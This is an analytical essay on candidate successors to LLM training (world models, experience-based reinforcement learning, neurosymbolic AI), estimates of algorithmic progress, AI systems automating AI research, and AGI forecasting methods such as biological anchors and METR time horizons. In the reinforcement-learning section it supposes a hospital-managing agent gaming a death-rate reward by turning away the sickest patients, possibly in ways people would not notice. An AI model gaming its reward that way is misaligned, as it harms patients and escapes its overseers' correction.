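Other developers build models that predict images, despite the computation required. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a realistic scene that an AI agent can explore, though Transformer reports that an agent can stay for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, says that such models produce "what a viewer would see, not what is".

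The difference matters when a robot has to act. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to control the same arm with the same kind of planner. With Cosmos, the planner took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and the arm never completed the pick-and-place task. The planner evaluated only a tenth as many candidate actions with Cosmos, which may explain some of the failures, but evaluating more would have taken even longer. Generated worlds may be more useful for training other AI systems, if the physics is accurate enough for the skills to carry over to the real world.

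### Do text predictors lack world models?

Supporters of these programmes often say that LLMs only learn how people describe the world, and have no model of the world itself. This claim is hard to assess because people use "world model" to mean different things. LeCun said on a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as quoted by ABC News in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, according to a Chinese overview, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026).

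A 2022 study tested whether a small transformer trained only to predict sequences also learns about the world that produced them. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, mostly from games of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training, it almost always predicted a legal move. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the colour of the piece on each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes were nearly always right. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a piece as the other colour, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This showed that the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

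In 2024, another team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and a probe could usually find the taxi's current position. But the models often treated two routes to the same junction differently, even though both should allow the same continuations. When the researchers drew the map implied by the models' directions, it contained impossible streets. Forced detours on 1% of turns cut the share of successful journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds.

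The New York team used a stricter test, and its models would also have looked good if judged by a probe alone. The training data also differed. Random Othello games reach many strange positions, and a network can predict legal moves in them only by keeping track of the board. Taxis that follow the shortest route rarely go anywhere unexpected, so a network can predict their turns well without knowing how to recover from a wrong one. The New York team trained another model on random journeys, and it handled detours far better. The team also found that a network trained on championship Othello games had a less coherent internal representation of the board than one trained on random games.

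So sequence predictors can learn world models, but accurate predictions don't prove that they have learned a good one. Neither study shows how good an LLM's world model is, since LLMs are much larger and learn from far more varied data. JEPA models can have the same weakness. When planning with V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data. A model that predicts representations also needs unusual actions in its training data before a planner can rely on it.

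### Reinforcement learning without human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (David Silver and Rich Sutton, 2025) predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". An agent that learns by trial and error gets plenty of this experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further. In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, one of the company's investors describes its method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would discover everything for itself, from basic movements to new science, and never stop learning.

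The precedent is Silver's AlphaZero, but board games have advantages that most work lacks. A computer can simulate a game perfectly and play it millions of times, and the rules determine who won. Self-play also supplies an evenly matched opponent at every stage, so even a beginner wins about half its games and can learn from the results.

An untrained agent at a computer terminal would rarely earn any reward. If it chose each character at random from 30 keys, it would need about 3 × 10²⁹ attempts on average to type a particular 20-character command. Developers could start with easier tasks or reward partial progress, but then they would be putting human knowledge into the tasks and rewards instead of the data. Sequoia describes the agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", and the people who build that world would have to decide what the agent should learn.

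Silver's former team faced a milder version of this problem in the video game StarCraft II. Its system AlphaStar, which reached the level of the best human players in 2019, began by imitating human games because the game was too complex to explore from scratch. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of AlphaStar's developers have joined Ineffable. They may have found a way to do without imitation, but AlphaZero's success doesn't show that they have.

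Silver and Sutton suggest taking rewards from real-world measurements, such as heart rate for a fitness assistant or exam results for a language tutor, and using people's feedback to adjust which measurements count. This would extend reinforcement learning to many tasks that no program can mark right or wrong, but it would also make the choice of measurements critical. A system that manages a hospital and is rewarded for a low death rate could increase its reward by turning away the sickest patients. People could correct that error once they noticed it, but an agent with superhuman skill might find others that they wouldn't notice.

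Sutton has since taken a different path from his co-author on the essay. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he founded Oak Lab in July with his collaborator Khurram Javed to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating its knowledge in the real world. If they are right, Ineffable's agent will have trouble outside the simulation its developers built. Otherwise, Oak Lab's agent will learn much more slowly than a rival that can train in thousands of simulations at once.

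### Combining networks with symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are poor at learning rules that apply to every case. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0. When it is then given an odd number, it wrongly ends the copy in 0. A program with the rule "output = input" would work for any number. Marcus wants AI to combine such rules, which operate on symbols, with networks that learn from data, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

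*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that "pure scaling has not worked" and that letting models reason for longer would help mostly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate plenty of checked examples. Marcus was right that progress would be fastest in those fields. He also thought that reasoning would probably not be enough to rescue generative AI, but LLMs have since helped to settle famous open problems. They have also become much better at solving planning problems in which researchers have renamed everything, which was a test of the weakness he described.

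Marcus's supporters can reply that some of these successes were neurosymbolic. Claude and Levent Alpöge relied on Lean, a symbolic proof checker, for their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Gemini 3 Flash solved huge block-stacking problems by passing them to a classical planner. If symbolic tools outside the network count, neurosymbolic AI is already a success, but it doesn't require replacing today's training method. There is much less evidence of success for systems with symbols inside the model itself.

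Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, is trying something closer to the second version. Cao thinks people invent ideas by continually revising a graph of concepts, and that an LLM with fixed parameters can't do this. In an early demonstration, the company's system proposed a strong, flexible and light material with layered scales like a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had also been publishing work on such structures for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show that the graph made a difference.

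*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot tackles ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, repeatedly changing the most promising candidates. It solved 13% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard.

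AlexNot is impressively efficient, but frontier LLMs score much higher when they can use far more computation than the contest allows. Case and Danger argue that symbols can make AI cheaper and easier to inspect, though they don't want a return to purely symbolic AI. Their argument could be right even if LLMs reach general AI without symbols.

### Funding

Investors have put far more money into world models and reinforcement learning than into neurosymbolic AI.

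| Company | Programme | Money raised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Joint-embedding prediction | $1.03 billion | "Research and building phase" |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | RL from experience | $1.1 billion | No product |
| World Labs (Li) | Generative world models | $1 billion in 2026 | Demonstrations of its Marble platform |
| Odyssey | Generative world models | $310 million | Its chief executive compares current world models to GPT-2 |
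| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million | Early demonstration |

The figure for AMI Labs comes from Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The description of its progress comes from one of the company's vice-presidents, quoted in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Kahn reports that Ineffable's seed round in April was Europe's largest ever and valued the company at $5 billion. The best robot results for LeCun's approach came from Meta, not AMI Labs, and the case for Ineffable still rests on Silver's work at DeepMind.

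These sums are weak evidence of whether the methods will work, because an investor who expects a hundredfold return from success breaks even on average if the chance of success is 1%. Companies also choose labels that attract funding. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would "call itself a world model to raise funding".

### How much of today's method would survive?

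Joint-embedding prediction would keep most of the current approach. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are transformers that learn by gradient descent, first from a broad dataset and then from a narrower one, and their parameters stay fixed in use. Unlike LLMs, they train on video instead of text, use a different loss, and rely on a planner that searches over actions. Developers can also combine JEPA with LLMs. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes VLA-JEPA, which adds this kind of prediction to a model pretrained on images and text. If LeCun is right about representations but wrong about LLMs being a dead end, his method could become part of LLM training.

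Silver's approach would drop pretraining on human data and use only reinforcement learning, which is now a late stage of training. AlphaZero was a deep network trained by gradient descent, and nothing in Ineffable's stated aims requires a different update rule. Steven Byrnes's brain-like learner would also do without pretraining on human text. Sutton says that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", but continual backpropagation, the method he and Javed propose for curing catastrophic forgetting, is still gradient descent, modified to regularly reset a few little-used units.

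Neurosymbolic systems range from an LLM with a proof checker, which uses all of today's training method, to AlexNot, which uses none of it. Most current proposals include a trained network, so a complete return to hand-written rules or program search looks unlikely.

Predicting that general AI will use large networks and gradient descent is therefore much safer than predicting that it will start from human writing. The first prediction could still hold if LeCun or Silver is right about how to reach general AI. The second would fail if Silver succeeded, and might fail if LeCun did.

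## What if AI systems design the next training method?

LeCun, Silver and others are looking for a replacement for today's training methods, while the leading companies keep improving those methods. AI systems now do part of the research. Automated research could keep LLMs ahead of other approaches or lead to a method that replaces LLMs.

### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability, owing to better methods. To measure it, researchers train models with an old method at several amounts of computation and plot how capable each one is. A better method shifts this curve, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, so that less computation reaches the same capability. The gain at capability *s* is

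*G*(*s*) = *O*(*s*) / *N*(*s*),

where *O* is the computation the old method needs to reach *s*, and *N* is what the new one needs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the gain is about 3.3.

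Comparing models from the whole field is harder because they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale and estimates an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. Earlier work by Epoch AI found about threefold for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and Dario Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. A reader of that post objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, which makes later models look like a great advance by comparison.

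Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks even the lower figures are misleading. He separates changes to the core learning algorithm from better data, chip-specific engineering, longer contexts and new training stages. For the core algorithm he relies mostly on *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that splitting a network into "experts" made training about twice as efficient and that five other well-known changes together multiplied efficiency by less than 1.5. After allowing for tricks that paper left out, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold.

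The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced, grows with the amount of computation. Byrnes imagines that this advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers had then switched to transformers in 2018 and changed nothing afterward except the amount of computation, the usual measurement would still show a tenfold improvement in methods by 2025. The only other change whose benefit grew with computation was a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training data. On this account, much of the measured progress came from using more computation with the transformer, which already existed in 2018.

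Two tests on small models support a slower rate. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for about a sixfold saving, which leaves a 100-fold saving from everything else, or a factor of 1.9 per year. Patel and Han (2026) compared public datasets and architectures in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* and found that from 2019 to 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains also come to a factor of 1.9 per year.

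| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time for the computation needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | About 1.3× | 2.5 years |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and data | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Epoch AI's earlier work | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months |
| Amodei's guess | Leading companies in 2025 | 4× | 6 months |
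| Ho and colleagues | Capabilities across many benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

The largest runs in Patel and Han's test used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a leading model, so the test barely captures changes that help only at large scale. We can also learn little from their test or nanochat about the later training stages that made models good at coding and mathematics. The sixfold figure is a better guide to how quickly the best systems improve, and the lower figures are a better guide to how quickly researchers find better learning algorithms.

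Recent evidence from inside the companies points to fast progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than people often assume.

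Kaplan and Byrnes could both be right if most of Anthropic's gains came from data and new training stages. OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with a slow rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning can't explain the change, because the loss is measured before that stage. More computation or better data might explain it, and the recent line is fitted to only a few models. Byrnes last revised his estimate in February 2026, just as the loss began to fall faster, so his estimate may already be out of date.

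### Is it still the same method?

If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1,300 in four years. That entire reduction could come from better data filters, attention that needs less computation and more efficient use of experts. LLMs would still be deep networks trained first to predict text. A specific recipe such as K2-Horizon's may be obsolete in a year or two even if developers keep the same sequence of stages for much longer.

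Measures of efficiency also leave out some of the most important changes. Byrnes points out that training on human preferences and RL with verifiable rewards are hard to express as savings in computation, because they changed what models could do. The rate of algorithmic progress is therefore weak evidence of whether a new paradigm is near.

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the figures for longer tasks.

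| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. People tend to delegate work they expect to go well, so the success rate across all research would probably be lower. But if researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the agents have improved more than the rise since March shows.

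According to OpenAI's earlier report from September, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The agents mostly wrote code, but they also did a growing amount of technical help and monitoring. High-level planning made up very little of their output, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

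Anthropic tracks how much of its research Claude "leads". Patel reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August. "Leads" suggests more responsibility than completing an assigned task, but it doesn't mean Claude chose the company's research direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More agent activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining whether it did. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation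 wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration is clearer with the unreleased models included. Outsiders can't check the role of AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

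Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require of researchers. Overall capability depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the method, so their growth rates add. Suppose computation supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth, and keeps growing at the same rate. To double the total, efficiency would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

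*R* = √(*L* × *E*),

where *R* is the rate at which researchers find improvements, *L* is their labour and *E* is the computation available for experiments. If *E* stays the same, making *R* two to three times as large takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that the true figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and a different formula would give a different answer.

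The formula also implies that ten times as much labour, with the same computation for experiments, produces improvements only 3.2 times as fast. John Schulman similarly told Patel that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the tasks the model does less well hold up the work.

### Improving the recipe or replacing it

Automated research may help the present recipe most, because agents do best when they can check a result quickly and with little compute. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Many early records came from changes to the architecture. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the official record list credited AI agents, alongside people, with four records. The agents' contributions included improving memory access and merging steps of a calculation,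 but none was a new way for a model to learn. Today's agents are much better, but the contest shows that automated search finds its first successes in making existing methods faster.

Changes that bring large gains only at scale are harder to find this way. In another of Davidson's invented examples, dividing a model into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory could run 100,000 of the smaller experiments with the compute needed for one of the larger ones, so an automated search would naturally rely on small experiments. It might then discard an idea whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Testing each idea at several sizes would help, but only if the trend already appears at sizes the laboratory has enough compute to test.

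Patel gives a reason to expect the opposite. AI systems are very persistent and good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, as in the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which used number theory to answer a question about plane geometry. They might therefore have put together the known pieces of the transformer sooner than people did. Agents also have no careers to protect, so a laboratory could assign a thousand of them to an unfashionable architecture without risking anyone's doctorate. That would reduce Sasha Rush's worry that people who train very large models become too conservative to try untested designs.

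Which of these happens could depend on the goal that laboratories give their agents. Replying to critics of his forecast, Patel names loss on unseen text as a measure of progress that a program can easily check. This measure only works for models that predict text, so it can't score V-JEPA 2, which predicts representations of video, or a game-playing system like AlphaZero. Patel also suggests measures that don't favour any paradigm, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Agents with these goals would have more reason to look beyond LLMs. But companies that need a better product within months will probably choose goals closer to what they sell.

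#### The objections Patel answered

Cindy Wu, one of the critics, argues that choosing the measure is most of the work of building general AI, since a system can raise its score without improving in the way people wanted. Patel replies that real advances in learning improve results on many measures at once. The transformer was built for translation but also worked well for generating text and images, and developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. These examples support Patel's point, but DQN's success on Atari was also real and easy to measure, and it did not lead to general agents in the way many researchers expected. A benchmark can show that an algorithm works on a task without showing whether progress on that task will lead to more general abilities.

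Wu also objects that somebody has to produce the data. Patel answers that machine learning researchers can improve data without being experts in any other subject. His study with Han supports this for pretraining, but it doesn't cover the records and exercises that human experts create for later stages. Byrnes says companies spend billions of dollars a year on this material.

Another critic, who uses AI at work every day, sees nothing like the gains Patel describes. Patel still considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and concedes much of this, but thinks AI research is an exception because so much of it has measurable results. If Patel is right, disappointing results in an ordinary office are weak evidence about AI research, and fast progress in AI research doesn't show that today's models can already do most other jobs.

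### Was Byrnes right about research tools?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes considered whether LLMs might discover the paradigm that replaces them. He expected them to help people find it, but only as a tool like Google or the programming library PyTorch.

For research on LLMs, this already looks wrong. PyTorch can't independently complete a task that would take a researcher three hours, and no earlier tool is known to have doubled a leading company's rate of progress within a year. But Byrnes was writing about discovering a new paradigm, and neither OpenAI's figures nor METR's show AI doing that. Most of the measured work has a clear goal that people chose. When Kapoor and colleagues had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

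Byrnes's other views give a reason to expect more from LLMs here. He thinks the next paradigm will need very little computation and that researchers playing with small models are most likely to find it. If he is right, experiments would need little computation, so a shortage of it would limit automated researchers much less than it does in work on LLMs. If labour had a weight of 0.8 in Cotra's formula instead of 0.5, ten times as much labour would speed up discovery 6.3 times instead of 3.2. The extra labour would still be wasted if the next paradigm depends on an insight that LLMs can't reach, which is closer to Byrnes's actual position.

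AI could greatly change how soon transformers are replaced, even without a dramatic breakthrough. If AI doubled the speed of the search for new architectures from now on, the Lindy's law estimate of the chance that transformers last four more years would fall from 69% to 53%. If AI sped up only work on existing architectures, the estimate would stay at 69% or rise, because a new architecture would have to beat a better LLM.

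Byrnes also writes that he isn't sure he cares whether LLMs find the new paradigm, because he worries about what happens after it is found. But the difference matters to forecasters, because people might take decades to discover the paradigm, while thousands of LLM agents could discover it soon after current methods make them good enough.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo and a fixed supply of computation

Patel discussed how far this could go with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates even without more chips or new data from the outside world. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo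 puts it above 50%. He thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing enormous amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly".

Kokotajlo's view therefore allows for a large change in methods, since pessimists say deep learning can't learn from far fewer examples. Erdil also expects progress. He predicts that AI in 2027 will beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

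Davidson sets out a common way to estimate whether such a feedback loop would sustain itself:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

In simple models, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more to research than the next one requires. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down as ideas get harder to find.

Some changes to training methods help more at larger scale, which complicates the estimate. In the past, developers found a method and then gave it more computation, which increased its advantage. With a fixed supply of computation, they would lose that gain. In Davidson's first example, the 2025 and 2026 methods differed by a factor of 3.3 at the scale of the newer model. At the 2025 scale, the factor might be only 2.5, which lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because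 companies probably compare methods every few months, before computation has grown much. But if *r* is close to 1, even a modest correction could decide the question, and the companies haven't published the data needed to calculate the correction.

The result also depends on how much current training methods can still improve. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten told Patel that his main uncertainty is how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are far below that limit and can approach it in small steps, automated research could improve LLMs greatly without a new paradigm. If small changes soon stop helping, automated research would use up the remaining improvements sooner. Laboratories would then have a reason to switch to a new paradigm, which Scott Alexander says they currently lack. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong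 diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

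## Which forecasting methods assume that training stays the same?

Forecasters have to estimate when general AI will arrive before they know whether automated research will refine LLMs or replace them. They usually extrapolate from the computation that developers can afford, the tasks that AI systems complete, or the judgement of people who know the field. A change of training method would affect each kind of forecast differently. Computation produces abilities only through some training method, so a forecast based on computation has to assume one. A forecast based on completed tasks doesn't have to mention training, but it assumes that other things stay the same.

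### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on computation is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, which would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This isn't the same as general AI, but Cotra expected that a single model with such effects would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, reduced that amount each year to allow for better methods, and looked for the year when a developer could afford it.

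Her main estimates of the computation come from a formula:

*C* = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^(*α*).

*C* is the number of operations that training takes, and *F* is the number the model performs per second of its experience. *P* is its number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^(*α*) is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. *H* is the length of one example in seconds, which Cotra called the effective horizon. The horizon is short if a developer can tell from a single word whether the model did well, and long if telling takes months, as it might for running a company.

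Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. Going by existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, it would need 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. Training would take about 6 × 10³⁰ operations if each example lasts one second, and about 2 × 10³⁸ if each lasts a year. Cotra thought any length from one second to a year was plausible.

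| Anchor | What training resembles | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴, which Cotra raised to a median of about 10²⁷ |
| Neural network | Training a 2020-style network that runs on slightly more computation than a brain | 10³¹ to 10³⁸, depending on the horizon |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ |

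Another anchor used the size of the human genome. Cotra gave the most weight to the neural network estimates, which most clearly assume that methods persist. They use the networks of 2020 to estimate both the ratio of computation to parameters and the number of training examples needed. The lifetime and evolution estimates don't depend on an architecture, but they assume that developers' methods will be roughly as efficient as a child's learning or natural selection. The yearly reduction in required computation also assumes that each new method only lowers the amount of computation the old one needed.

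Cotra described the coming method rather well, more than two years before ChatGPT. In her example, an automated customer service agent would learn from internet text, then imitate recorded calls, then improve through reinforcement learning (RL) on people's ratings. For code, she suggested rewards that depend partly on whether a program runs and passes its tests, which is close to RL with verifiable rewards. She also thought developers might train models to carry out short steps of reasoning and string them together into long decisions. Her forecast of the date was much less accurate, with a median in the early 2050s.

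#### Yudkowsky's objection and the wrong parameter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the whole approach was flawed because an artificial system would use computation differently from a brain, making the brain's total a poor guide to what the system needs. He also expected a change of paradigm, which nobody could model as a reduction in the computation that existing methods need. Nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, for example, but people could by 1920. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected general AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

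Scott Alexander compared the forecast with events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's report card on a later version of the model. Cotra had expected effective computation, meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was 200%. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the growth rates. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the model left out. Growth by a factor of a trillion would take 22 years at the expected rate and under 12 at the measured one. When Crox put the measured rates into the later version, its date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

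Cotra's 30% came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year, which she lowered because she thought progress on general AI would be slower than on a simple benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model, which the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out when the report was new.

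So the forecast failed because methods improved much faster than Cotra assumed, although the basic approach stayed the same. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky's paradigm shift hasn't happened. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend, too small to be a paradigm shift. This is fair if the paradigm is deep learning, but the way progress is measured also favors his conclusion. Anyone who measures efficiency by results will record a new method as faster algorithmic progress, and so could miss a change of paradigm.

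The model can account for some surprises of this kind. If a new method suddenly needed a thousandth of the computation, the date would come less than three years earlier at the measured growth rate, because growth alone would have produced the same thousandfold gain in that time. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest where more computation can't substitute for a new method. If Steven Byrnes is right that LLMs can't learn as people do at any scale, more computation will never get them to general AI, and the date depends on when somebody finds a method that can.

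Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more practical criticism that Cotra had treated the uncertain rates as single numbers. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have made such dates look much more likely, without requiring her to foresee any new method.

### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure that makes no reference to computation. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

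*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^(*b*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. With *b* = 1, the chance rises to 80% for tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

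The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. That is log₂(2,000/27) = 6.2 doublings away, which would take 22 months.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | When the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
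|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Recent models, as of November 2026 | Autumn 2028 |
| 131 days | 2023 to January 2026 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | Mid-2030 |

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, including uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at the present pace that would shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested. If it did, the growth rate could be wrong.

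#### What has to hold until 2028

Somebody would have to find 2,000-hour tasks comparable to the present ones. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't simply divide up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks. Timing three people on each of 20 year-long tasks would take 60 years of skilled labour, and many of those people would probably fail or leave.

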